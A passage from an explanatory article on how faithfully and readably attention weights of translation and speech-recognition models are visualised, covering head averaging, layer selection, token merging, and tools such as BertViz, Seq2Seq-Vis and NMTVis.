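# Faithfulness and readability in visualising attention weights of sequence-to-sequence models

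## What attention weights are and what makes a picture of them faithful

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into its French translation or a recording into its transcript. Most such models compute attention weights. At each output step, the model gives every input position a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for that step sum to 1. Researchers and engineers draw these weights as heatmaps, or as lines of varying width between two rows of words, and use the drawings to judge which input words an output word came from. Whether they can do so safely depends on two kinds of faithfulness that are easily confused. The picture must be faithful to the weights, meaning that a reader can correctly recover them from it, or at least correctly answer a stated question about them. The weights must also be faithful to the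 computation, meaning that they correctly indicate what the model's output depended on.

### Encoder, decoder and attention

Sequence-to-sequence models have two halves. The encoder turns each position of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents that position in its context. The decoder produces the output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, feeding each token into its next step. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, the encoder processes an utterance in a single parallel pass. The decoder then works token by token, which takes most of the running time, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues note in *Whisper-Flash* (2026).

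Early neural translators passed a single vector from encoder to decoder, so a 50-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this bottleneck hurt the translation of long sentences. They kept one vector per source word and let the decoder use a new mixture of these vectors at every step. In their English-to-French experiment, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. The new model also performed well on sentences of 50 words or more, where the old model's performance dropped steeply.

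For output position i and input position j, their method computes a score, then a weight, then a sum:

- score: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)
- attention weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
- context vector: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the encoder's vector for input position j, sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state just before output token i, and a is a small network trained with the rest of the model to score how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into weights. Its exponential makes every score positive, and its division makes the results sum to 1. Attention passes the context vector on to the rest of the decoder.

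Softmax gives every position a weight above zero unless the model masks it out, so a complete picture has a mark, however faint, for every unmasked pair of words. The weights are also relative. Adding 10 to every score in a step leaves the weights unchanged, so a weight of 0.8 means that a position scored well above the others, not that its score was high in absolute terms.

The Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), keeps this scheme but gives each input position two vectors for two jobs. The key serves for scoring. The value vector is what attention multiplies by the weight and adds up. The decoder supplies a query, and the score is the dot product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) divided by the square root of their length dₖ. For all output steps at once:

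Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The division is there because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ. Large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are almost zero.

A Transformer also runs attention many times. Each layer, or stage, of the model contains several attention computations, called heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned projections and softmax. The original model had six decoder layers with eight heads each, so each output token had 48 separate sets of weights over the input. Meta's translation model NLLB-200, in the 600-million-parameter version that *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines, has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so each output token has 192 sets. To show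 a single set of weights for each token, someone has to choose one of these sets or average several.

### One output step in numbers

Suppose a model is translating "the black cat" into French. It has produced "le" and is about to produce "chat". This example uses one attention head and invented numbers. The keys have four components, so √dₖ is 2, and the value vectors have two to keep the arithmetic short.

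| Source word | Query · key | Score (divided by 2) | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| black | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 4) |
| cat | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (2, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. These three weights form the attention row for this step in this head. The context vector is 0.114 × (1, 0) + 0.042 × (0, 4) + 0.844 × (2, 1), or about (1.80, 1.01).

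The word "black" has only 4 per cent of the weight, but it supplies 0.17 of the 1.01 in the second entry of the context vector, about a sixth, because its value vector is long. A heatmap of this row would show one dark cell and two pale ones but not the lengths of the value vectors, so most people would conclude that "black" hardly mattered.

### Cross-attention and the systems that have it

Transformers use the same attention formula in three places. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, so the weights connect output to input. Self-attention in the encoder relates input positions to one another. Self-attention in the decoder relates each output position to the output so far, and the model masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity. A picture meant to show which source word led to which target word shows cross-attention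 weights. These weights apply to encoder vectors rather than the words themselves, and encoder self-attention may already have mixed "the" and "black" into the vector for "cat" before the decoder uses it.

Some recent models merge the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation, with a single softmax over the input and the output so far. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes an encoder-decoder that does this, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) also explains the design. A row of weights might then give a total of 0.6 to the source words and 0.4 to the words already produced. Anyone who draws only the source words must either show rows that sum to less than 1 or rescale them, which hides the missing weight.

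Cross-attention still covers a good part of speech recognition. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, assembled 29 open multilingual models, most of them from among the 400 most-downloaded speech recognition repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nine are sequence-to-sequence models: seven versions of Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2 and Cohere Transcribe. Twelve pass the audio to a language model instead, and the other eight use CTC or transducer designs, which match text to audio without cross-attention. Sequence-to-sequence models are also still competitive. Cohere's model, which has a large encoder and a light decoder, topped an English leaderboard in March with an average of 5.42 per cent of words wrong, against 7.44 for Whisper large-v3 (Cohere, 2026).

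Translation is more mixed. Google has brought the translation abilities of Gemini, its general-purpose model, into Google Translate, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT, Llama and Qwen among the language models that drop the encoder and cross-attention. In those models, the source sentence is part of the prompt, and self-attention takes over the role of cross-attention. But Meta's newest translation family uses both designs. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoder-only system alongside OMT-NLLB, a three-billion-parameter encoder-decoder that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. OMT-NLLB's training repeats the history above. The decoder first receives one pooled vector per sentence, so softmax over that single position can only return 1 and there is nothing to draw. The team then removes that bottleneck and trains the decoder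 to attend to every token.

Researchers still draw pictures of attention weights. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (2026) extracts cross-attention from the last decoder layer of NLLB or mBART, both multilingual translation models, plots it as heatmaps, and takes low entropy (weight concentrated on few words) as a sign of precise alignment. But entropy would be just as low if the weight were concentrated on the wrong word.

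### From the computation to the reader

To make a picture of attention, a program saves attention weights from a run of the model, and a drawing routine turns some or all of them into marks. A reader looks at the marks and forms a belief, usually about how the model computed its output. The picture can be unfaithful because the weights misrepresent what the output depended on. It can also be unfaithful because the drawing misrepresents the weights, for instance by leaving out weak lines. Readability concerns how the reader interprets the picture.

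*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a debugging tool for translation models and uses it to trace a translation error. A German-to-English model rendered a sentence about when "it gets dark in the streets" as "when it gets to the streets", losing the word "dunkel" (dark). The tool draws attention as lines whose width follows the weight. The analyst sees a thick line to "dunkel" at the point where "dark" should have appeared and rules out attention as the cause. The analyst then finds that the model rated "to" only slightly above "dark", and that beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial translations, never considered "dark". Forcing "dark" at that point produces the right translation.

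The diagnosis of a search error looks sound, but the step that ruled out attention as the cause is weaker than it seems. It assumes that the width of the line tracks the attention weight, and that the weight tracks how much information reached the prediction. Printing the weight as a number would settle the first point. On the second, the near tie between "to" and "dark" suggests that some information about "dunkel" reached the prediction, but not that it came through the connection drawn as the thick line, since the encoder's vectors for neighbouring words may also carry information about "dunkel".

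### Faithful to the weights

An attention matrix is a graph whose nodes are words and whose weighted links join input words to output words. Researchers who draw large networks encountered pretty but misleading pictures well before people commonly drew attention weights. Nguyen, Eades and Hong (2013), in *On the Faithfulness of Graph Visualizations*, argued that the usual aims of graph drawing, such as few crossing lines and a small drawing area, are necessary but not sufficient. Nguyen and Eades (2017) developed the idea in *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations*, where they treat a view as a function V that maps data d, under settings s such as screen size, to a picture V(d, s). A second function, P, maps the picture to what the viewer takes from it. A question about the data can then have three answers: T_D, which an ideal reader would compute from the data; T_L, which an ideal reader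 would get from the picture; and T_K, which the actual viewer gives.

A view is information-faithful if different data always give different pictures, so that someone could in principle rebuild the data from the drawing. Edge bundling, which gathers neighbouring lines into thick strands, violates this badly. Nguyen and Eades show two networks that differ in almost 10 per cent of their links but have identical bundled drawings. An attention view that only draws a line from each output word to the source word with the largest weight is also unfaithful, because it shows the row above (0.114, 0.042, 0.844) and the row (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) as the same line from "chat" to "cat".

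Task-faithfulness asks for less. A view has it for a given question if the answer from the picture equals the answer from the data,

T_L(V(d, s)) = T_D(d),

for every d. The one-line view passes for the question "which source word got the largest weight?" and fails for "did any source word get more than half?". An information-faithful view is task-faithful for every question, provided the ideal reader can extract everything in it, but a view can serve one question perfectly and be useless for the next. So calling an attention picture faithful without naming the question is close to empty, unless the picture shows every number.

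A view is change-faithful if changes in the picture match changes in the data. In a heatmap with only five greys, one for each fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, a weight that rises from 0.19 to 0.21 changes shade, but one that rises from 0.21 to 0.39 does not, even though the second increase is nine times as large. This matters when someone compares two attention pictures, for example from before and after further training.

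Nguyen and Eades write that faithfulness is "not a boolean concept" and sketch a measure for each kind, stressing that these are only examples. For information, the measure is 1 divided by the number of data sets (with their settings) that produce the same picture. Attention weights vary continuously, so with any rounding a vast number of data sets produce the same picture, and the measure is practically zero for a fine heatmap as well as a crude one. The measure for tasks, 1/(Δ + 1), is more useful. Δ is the distance between the answer from the picture and the true answer, so if the picture gives 0.80 for a weight of 0.844, the result is about 0.96. For change, they start from the statistician Edward Tufte's lie factor, which is the size of the change in the picture divided by the size of the change in the data and should ideally be 1. But their normalised score, exp(−lie factor), is highest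 when the picture does not change at all, so their definition in words is a better guide here.

Readability has three parallel forms. A picture is information-readable if the viewer can take in everything in it, so that two pictures which look the same to the viewer are pictures of the same data. It is task-readable if the viewer's answer equals the one the picture supports, that is, if T_K(P(V(d, s))) = T_L(V(d, s)). It is change-readable if the viewer stays oriented from one picture to the next, which graph-drawing researchers call preserving the mental map. None of these forms depends on whether the picture is accurate, so a clear drawing of the wrong numbers can still be readable.

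Faithfulness and readability may conflict, and Nguyen and Eades expect this most with large data, where the screen may have fewer pixels than the graph has elements. They mention network maps that drop links of small weight to make the stronger ones stand out. Reordering the rows and columns of a matrix so that related items sit together helps the viewer and loses no information, but collapsing rows to save space does lose some. A picture of attention over three source words can be both faithful and readable, while one covering a paragraph of text and 192 heads requires a trade-off.

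### Faithful to the computation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for the link between weights and computation. It distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how the model reached it.

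Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system to show why an explanation's usefulness is no test of its faithfulness. The system explains each answer with a heatmap over the input, which highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because a sensible-looking heatmap would go with a correct answer, but every heatmap would misrepresent the model. From this and similar cases, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. If people could judge faithfulness by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The two also rule out testing against human-made correct answers, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

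In the first attention heatmaps, Bahdanau and colleagues displayed four sentence pairs in greyscale and found that the weights agreed well with intuition. In "European Economic Area", for example, the bright cells followed the reversed word order of the French. This agreement is evidence of plausibility. It may also hint at faithfulness, since the model had no human alignments to imitate, but under Jacovi and Goldberg's rules it does not count as a test of faithfulness. They apply the same rule to the view, held by some researchers, that attention is inherently interpretable. They treat this view as a claim like any other, open to stress tests in which an experimenter interferes with a run and records whether the output changes.

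They find that any such heatmap rests on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, though they do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption is true within a single head when the weights are fixed, because the context vector is a sum. Later layers combine that sum with much else non-additively, so the assumption becomes less accurate with every step towards the output.

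The two kinds of faithfulness also have to be checked differently. Whoever draws a picture of attention weights can compare it with the weights themselves. There is no similar record of what the model depended on, so experimenters have to infer that from how the model behaves. A user study in which viewers read every weight correctly would show that the picture conveys the weights accurately, but not whether the weights reflect what the model depended on.

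Jacovi and Goldberg last argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore always find a counter-example, and they observe that much of the literature had done this, both for attention and for other methods. They prefer a scale on which a method can be faithful enough for a purpose, with the degree measured for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. They leave the formal measure as an open problem.

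The argument seems right about strict faithfulness, but an explanation that loses some information may still keep what a given reader wanted to know. The same distinction separates information-faithful from task-faithful pictures. For attention weights, a usable claim would name the model, the head, the kind of word and the question, and would give a rate, such as how often the source word with the largest weight is also the one whose removal changes the translation most. That rate would need to be measured again for each new model.

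## Choosing which weights to show

When the 192-head version of NLLB-200 generates a twenty-token translation, it computes 3,840 rows of cross-attention. Most pictures show no more than twenty, so the person preparing the picture must drop most of the rows or blend them, and often does so by accepting a software default.

### Getting the weights out of the model

Transformers, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face, offers several routines for computing attention. All of them perform the same computation, according to *Attention backends* in the library's version 5.12 documentation. The basic routine, called eager, is slow because it stores the full matrix of weights in memory. The others rearrange the arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention-2, for example, works through small blocks in fast on-chip memory, so it never has a complete matrix to return.

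By default, Transformers uses SDPA, a fast routine built into PyTorch, the software it runs on. According to *Add support for sdpa*, a 2024 update to Transformers, SDPA does not support returning attention weights, so requesting them triggers a warning and a switch to eager mode. Some versions stop with an error instead. The restriction also affects uses other than visualisation. In a forum thread, *Help me understand output_attentions*, a developer reports that word-level timestamps from Whisper seemed to work only in eager mode. Requesting eager mode explicitly is safest, either when loading the model or later, since the current version of the library can switch routines without reloading the model.

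PyTorch's own attention module returns weights on request, but by default it averages them over all heads first. Checking that each row sums to 1 will not reveal this, because an average of such rows also sums to 1. The only sign is that the saved array has no dimension for heads, and the separate heads cannot be recovered from it.

### Free decoding and forced output

The weights can come from free decoding, where the model chooses each token, or from a forced run, where the user supplies the output and the model merely processes it. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, write a decoding step as

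yₖ, aₖ = Dec(h, y₀ … yₖ₋₁)

where h stands for the encoder's vectors, yₖ for the token produced and aₖ for its attention weights. The weights depend only on the input and the tokens so far. Forcing the model to repeat its own output should therefore give the same weights as free decoding, apart from rounding. This allows a convenient shortcut: decode with a fast routine, then feed the finished output back through the model once in eager mode. It also avoids having to trace which rows belong to the winning candidate in a beam search.

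Forcing the decoder to follow a sentence other than the model's own output doesn't show how the model produced that output. The encoder-decoder example in the instructions for BertViz, an interactive attention viewer by Jesse Vig, supplies both "She sees the small elephant." and "Sie sieht den kleinen Elefanten." The weights therefore come from a run in which the decoder was given the German sentence, whether or not it would have produced it. This matters most when someone is investigating an error. If they force the corrected translation, the decoder's history no longer contains the wrong words, and the weights after that point don't come from the run that went wrong.

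The same words can give different attention weights when they are split into different tokens. Yeh and colleagues had Whisper transcribe each recording, then split the transcript into single characters and forced the model to process those. For each recording, they used the true timings to pick the head that best located the ends of words. On TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, the F1 score (which combines missed and spurious boundaries, with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds) rose from 76.0 with ordinary tokens to 90.4 with characters. Using characters clearly improves the timestamps, but the resulting weights are more doubtful as an explanation of the transcript, since Whisper did not write it character by character.

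### Which word a row belongs to

At each step the decoder reads the latest token and predicts the next one, so either token could label that step's row of weights. Yeh and colleagues label the row with the token that the step produces. The BertViz example labels it with the token just read, so its row for "kleinen" (small) comes from the step that predicts the start of "Elefanten". If the largest weight in that row falls on "small", the head appears correctly aligned under BertViz's labels and one word late under the other convention. The example also has no row for the prediction of "Sie", because the supplied sequence begins with that word.

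This kind of mistake is easy to miss because, when two languages have similar word order, shifting every label by one still leaves a neat diagonal. A caption should state which convention the picture uses. Anyone who wants to know why a word appeared needs the row for the step that produced it.

### Merging pieces into words

Translation models often split words into pieces, but readers want to see whole words. The usual method is to sum the weights over the pieces of an input word and average them over the pieces of an output word. Suppose a model translates "zweisprachigen", split into "zwei" and "sprachigen", as "bi" and "lingual". The weights on the two German pieces are 0.50 and 0.20 in the row for "bi", and 0.10 and 0.60 in the row for "lingual". Summing over the German pieces gives 0.70 in each row, so the mean of the two rows is also 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for the rest of the sentence.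 Averaging over the German pieces would give 0.35 and summing over the English pieces would give 1.40, and in either case the row would no longer sum to 1.

The merged row is correct as a share, but it doesn't show that the attention for "bi" was mostly on "zwei" and the attention for "lingual" mostly on "sprachigen". Merging also gives more weight to words with many pieces. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten pieces, a word of four pieces receives 0.40 and a word of one piece receives 0.10. Rare words and names tend to split into more pieces, so they can look important for this reason alone.

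Some researchers use the weights from one of a word's tokens instead of averaging over all of them. *UMAI* (2026), which works with the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR, takes the weights from the step that produces the word's first token. This preserves a row of weights the model actually computed, but leaves out what the model attended to while producing the rest of the word.

### Averaging heads

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce many heads to one row. Here are two invented heads at the same output step:

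| | the | black | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Head B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each head concentrates on one word, but the average is split evenly between two. Two heads that each had weights of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 would produce the same average, so the averaged picture is not information-faithful to the heads. It can also put the largest weight on a word that has the largest weight in neither head. For example, weights of (0.54, 0.44, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.44, 0.54) average to (0.28, 0.44, 0.28), which gives "black" the largest weight. The model never uses the averaged row, since each head applies its own weights to its own value vectors.

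Averaging attention heads can match saliency maps better than any single head does. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared the cross-attention of an English speech recogniser with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the audio matters by masking parts and recording how the predictions change. The model had six decoder layers with eight heads each. The best single head had a correlation of 0.521 with the saliency maps. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer raised this to 0.588, even though none of those heads exceeded 0.517. The average over all 48 heads reached 0.577.

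A likely reason is that the useful heads attend to roughly the same stretch of audio but make different errors, which partly cancel when averaged. In the table above, the heads attend to different words, so averaging loses the information. Choosing the layer mattered much more than choosing between one head and several. The average for the first layer had a correlation of only 0.111. Papi and colleagues also normalised the attention weights before comparing them, to limit the effect of attention sinks, so their result does not carry over directly to a heatmap of raw averages.

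### How NMTVis came to show one layer

*Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) presents NMTVis, a system for people who translate long documents. It translates the document, helps the user find and correct suspicious sentences, and then trains the model further on the corrections. For each sentence, it shows attention weights as lines of varying thickness, much as Seq2Seq-Vis does. A preset threshold hides lines with very low weights.

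The team designed this view for an LSTM, an older recurrent model, and then adapted it to the Transformer. They thought showing separate heads would be too complex for end users, so they averaged the heads within each decoder layer. Averaging all the layers connected almost every source word to almost every target word, and the early layers looked similar. The final layer looked more like an alignment but put too much weight on the last source token, a common attention sink. The second-to-last layer gave a picture similar to the LSTM's, so they adopted it "as a compromise". They also used that layer to calculate the metrics users filter sentences by, so the choice affects both which sentences users open and what they see in them.

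Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, had found the same tangle of lines in a convolutional translation model with 15 encoder layers and 15 decoder layers. Each layer attended to only part of the input, but adding the layers together seemed to connect everything. Rikters and Pinnis (2018), in *Debugging Translations of Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation Systems*, extended the tool to Transformers. They designed it for researchers and developers looking for faulty output, who will probably tolerate a more complicated view than a translator would.

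The tangle is a problem for such users because they may take it for a failed translation. *Hybrid Machine Translation by Combining Output from Multiple Machine Translation Systems* (Rikters, 2019) describes lines that connect everything to everything as a possible sign of failure, and gives the example of a headline about a boy who survived a shooting, for which the model produced an unrelated Latvian sentence. Someone who has learned this rule could reject a good translation after seeing a picture averaged over layers. Tidy lines can also mislead. When a model copied an English headline instead of translating it, the lines ran straight down, one to each word, and the tool's attention-based confidence score was 95 per cent.

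### Choosing a layer by its looks

Munz and colleagues chose the second-to-last layer because it looked like an alignment. Since they would have rejected a layer that didn't, the resemblance cannot count as evidence that the model aligns words, let alone that its output depended on those connections. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the choice rested on plausibility. It also hid a real feature of the weights, since the final layer put heavy weight on the last token, whatever the reason.

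The choice can be defended reasonably well on practical grounds, because a translator uses NMTVis to find errors, and for that it does not much matter why a layer is useful. Munz and colleagues read missing lines as a possible sign that the model left a word untranslated. In two cases they show, the LSTM dropped the end of a sentence, and the Transformer dropped "zweisprachigen" (bilingual) but still produced a fluent English sentence, so the omission would be hard to spot. The dropped words had very low attention weights in both cases.

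Two cases are too few to establish how reliably a missing line indicates an untranslated word. That would require counting how many unconnected source words lack a translation and how many untranslated words still have a line. A missing line only means that the head average in one layer fell below the threshold at every output step. The word may have received strong attention in another layer, or a little attention from each of many output words. A source word that receives 0.04 from each of ten output words has a coverage of 0.40, but a threshold of 0.05 would remove all ten lines.

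The user study did not test the choice of Transformer layer, because its early prototype used the LSTM. Eleven volunteers from the team's university, six visualisation experts and five language-processing experts, tried the prototype on a German Wikipedia article about autonomous driving. They rated the attention view 5.6 out of 7 for effectiveness and 6.2 for ease of understanding. The questionnaire asked for opinions and did not measure how many errors people found. The ratings are some evidence that the view is readable, but the participants were more expert than the intended users.

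A better procedure would choose the layer using one set of sentences and check it on another, against evidence not used to choose it. That evidence could be a translator's list of omitted words if the goal is to find omissions, but it would have to be a stress test if the goal is to support claims about the computation.

### Heads are not equally important

The older evidence against treating all heads alike comes from translation. Voita and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a gate on each of the 48 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-Russian model, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They could remove 38 heads while losing only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be removed tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

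This main result concerns the encoder, and cross-attention heads were harder to remove. When Voita and colleagues let training close gates throughout the model, translation quality had not dropped with 30 of the 48 cross-attention heads left (29.62 BLEU against 29.6 originally). With 12 left, along with 5 encoder heads and 9 decoder self-attention heads, the score was 28.90. A view that gives all 48 equal space, or equal weight in an average, will therefore probably include many heads that could be removed with little loss of translation quality.

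The removed heads may still have mattered in the original model, because training continued during the removal and Voita and colleagues saw some functions move to the surviving heads. Sharpness is also an unreliable guide to importance. Using a method that traces a prediction back through the network, they found that heads which concentrate on one token were mostly the more relevant ones. But the most relevant head in the encoder's first layer, which tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence, had a low average maximum weight, so someone choosing heads for their crisp heatmaps would probably have left it out.

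### Selecting heads by measurement

Recent work mostly selects heads by scoring them. Yeh and colleagues needed a score that doesn't require the true word timings. For each of the 384 heads in the medium-sized Whisper model, they added up the lengths (ℓ2 norms) of all rows and columns of the attention matrix. A row that puts all its weight on one audio frame has length 1, and a row spread evenly over T frames has length 1/√T, so heads with concentrated attention score higher. Heads that keep attending to the same frame score lower because of the column lengths. If K output tokens each put all their weight on a different frame, the column lengths add up to K, but if they all put it on the same frame, the total is only √K.

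They then averaged the highest-scoring heads for each recording, using characters as tokens. The results cover TIMIT and AMI, a collection of recorded meetings:

| Heads averaged | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | All 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on TIMIT | 35.2 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 42.4 |
| F1 on AMI | 43.5 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 28.0 |
| Best head included, TIMIT | 0% | 49.5% | 77.1% | 83.2% | 100% |
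| Best head included, AMI | 0% | 61.3% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 100% |

The score roughly measures how much a head's attention map looks like an alignment, but the highest-scoring head was never the best at locating words. Yeh and colleagues note that several heads resemble alignments without matching the word boundaries. Averaging five or ten good candidates makes up for this, while averaging all the heads obscures the good ones. Papi and colleagues found that averaging all the heads did much less harm, but their model had 48 heads instead of 384, and blur lowers a correlation over the whole map less than it lowers accuracy within a 50-millisecond tolerance.

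Yeh and colleagues also argue against fixed lists of heads, and recommend choosing heads separately for each recording. With ordinary tokens, the fixed list in Whisper's official release scored 41.2 on TIMIT, while averaging the upper half of the decoder's layers scored 64.0. Choosing heads for each recording is sensible for timestamps but awkward for pictures, because pictures made from different heads are hard to compare, and each new choice is another opportunity to find a head that happens to look right.

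*UMAI* fits the weight of each head in the average to data. The fitting procedure rewards combinations of heads that attend to the correct stretch of audio for each word. Of the 448 decoder heads in Qwen3-ASR, one received 0.91 of the total weight, and only three others received more than 0.001. A plain average would give each head 1/448, or about 0.002.

For translation, *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a similar selection in Gemma, a language model without separate cross-attention. The team used GPT-5-mini to align the words of existing translations, then scored each head by how often its largest weight fell on the aligned source word and kept the best eight for each language pair. These heads were few and clustered in the later layers. In 78 test cases, only 17 per cent of the attention went to source words and 81 per cent went to other parts of the prompt, so a picture of the source words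 alone would leave out most of the weight.

These methods all select heads that agree with an alignment or with word timings, or that resemble an alignment. That is a good reason to use the heads for alignment, but it doesn't show whether they contributed more to the output than the heads left out. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) picked ten cross-attention heads in a speech recogniser by their agreement with true word timings, then trained the model to make the average of those heads match the timings. If a picture of the trained heads shows clean blocks of attention over each word, it shows what the model was trained to produce.

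## Drawing the weights: heatmaps, connecting lines and interactive views

The two basic ways to draw a chosen set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, are as a grid of coloured cells and as lines between words. Most interactive tools combine or repeat these forms. Both can fail to show some weights, even when the program doesn't deliberately leave any out.

### The matrix heatmap

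Bahdanau and colleagues put the English source words along one axis and the French output words along the other, with one cell for each pair. Black stood for a weight of 0 and white for 1. Many later heatmaps use dark cells for high weights, so without a legend a reader may mistake high weights for low ones.

In a heatmap, each pair of source and target words has its own cell, and no cell covers another. A bright diagonal shows that the two languages follow the same word order, and a break in it shows reordering. A heatmap also shows clearly when attention is divided between words. For example, the form of the French article depends on the next word, and when one model translated "the man" as "l' homme", its weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man". The heatmap shows this as two fairly bright cells side by side.

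Heatmaps become too large when the texts are long. Three of the four published examples were chosen at random from sentences of 10 to 20 words, which need at most a few hundred cells. A 400-word article with a 60-word summary needs 24,000, and at 15 pixels per word the article's axis is 6,000 pixels long, about three times the width of an ordinary screen. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, add that text in a heatmap is hard to read as prose because each token has its own row or column.

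### Lines between two rows of words

A line view sets the source and the output side by side and joins their words with lines that the reader can follow from one side to the other. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes the best-known version, the head view of BertViz, which Vig adapted from a tool that Llion Jones wrote for encoder-decoder Transformers. Each head has its own colour, and stronger lines show larger weights. Users can switch heads on and off or select one word to see only its lines.

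They need these controls because the number of lines grows quickly. Thirty source words and thirty output words make 30 × 30 = 900 lines for one head. A model with 48 cross-attention heads, like the original Transformer, has 43,200. Each pair of source words also produces one crossing with each pair of output words. Thirty words form 435 pairs, so a single head has 435 × 435 = 189,225 crossings.

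According to its source code, one such viewer, *babi_attention.js*, draws each line 2 pixels wide across a gap of 150 pixels and allows 22.5 pixels of height per word. With thirty words on each side, the gap has an area of 150 × 675 = 101,250 square pixels. The 900 lines have an area of at least 300 square pixels each, or 270,000 in total, so an average point in the gap lies under at least 2.7 lines. The viewer reduces the clutter by making each line only as opaque as its weight. A head that concentrates on one source word per output word produces about thirty visible lines over a faint haze, while a diffuse head produces mostly haze.

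The same code shows how a display can change the apparent strength of a weight. When several heads are on, it divides each line's opacity by the number of heads. Lines from different heads for the same pair of words lie on top of one another. If all eight heads in a layer put their full weight on the same source word, each line has an opacity of 1/8, and the eight together reach 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 0.66. With only one head on, the line would be fully opaque. The code also drops the division when the user points at a word, so with eight heads on, a weight of 0.8 jumps from an opacity of 0.1 to 0.8.

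A heatmap doesn't have this clutter. At 5 by 5 pixels per cell, all 43,200 weights fit without overlapping in about half of a 1920 by 1080 screen, but the cells are too small to leave room for the words.

### Colouring the text under the pointer

For long texts, a third form shows one attention row at a time. Abigail See's *Attention Visualizer* (attn_vis) displays an article and its machine-written summary. When the reader points at a summary word, the tool colours each article word by its weight in that word's row. See built it for the summarisation model in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017). That model can copy words from the article as well as generate its own. For models of this type, the tool also displays the probability that the model generated each word.

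The 400-word article now needs 400 coloured words in ordinary running text instead of 24,000 cells. The tool also marks where the model's input ended. If the model received only the first 200 words of a 500-word article, the remaining 300 have no weight, whereas a word the model received but gave almost no attention has a weight near zero. Without the mark, both kinds of word would look uncoloured.

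The drawback is that the reader has to remember the other rows. To find out whether the summary drew on the article's last paragraph, the reader must point at every summary word in turn. The view also doesn't show coverage, the total attention a source word receives over all output steps. Pointing at each word is less of a burden for a translated sentence, and the online demonstration *Visualize Attentions in Translated Text (English to Chinese)* uses the same method for cross-attention.

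### Small views of every head

The model view in BertViz shows all heads in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head. For BERT-Large, an encoder-only model, the grid would have 24 × 16 = 384 small views. Vig uses the model view to look for heads that might help detect paraphrases. Heads that connect the two sentences of a pair can be recognised by their cross-hatch shape, and clicking on one enlarges it and shows the words.

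The thumbnails show only the rough shape of each head's attention. If the 192 cross-attention heads of the NLLB-200 version described earlier fill a 1920 by 1080 screen, each gets 120 by 90 pixels, and thirty words lie 3 pixels apart. At that spacing, a reader can tell a diagonal from a fan of lines that all end at the last token, but not which of two neighbouring words received the weight. According to the *BertViz* instructions, the tool suits shorter inputs and may run slowly with long texts or large models, in which case loading only some of the layers may help.

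### Plots that pool many sentences

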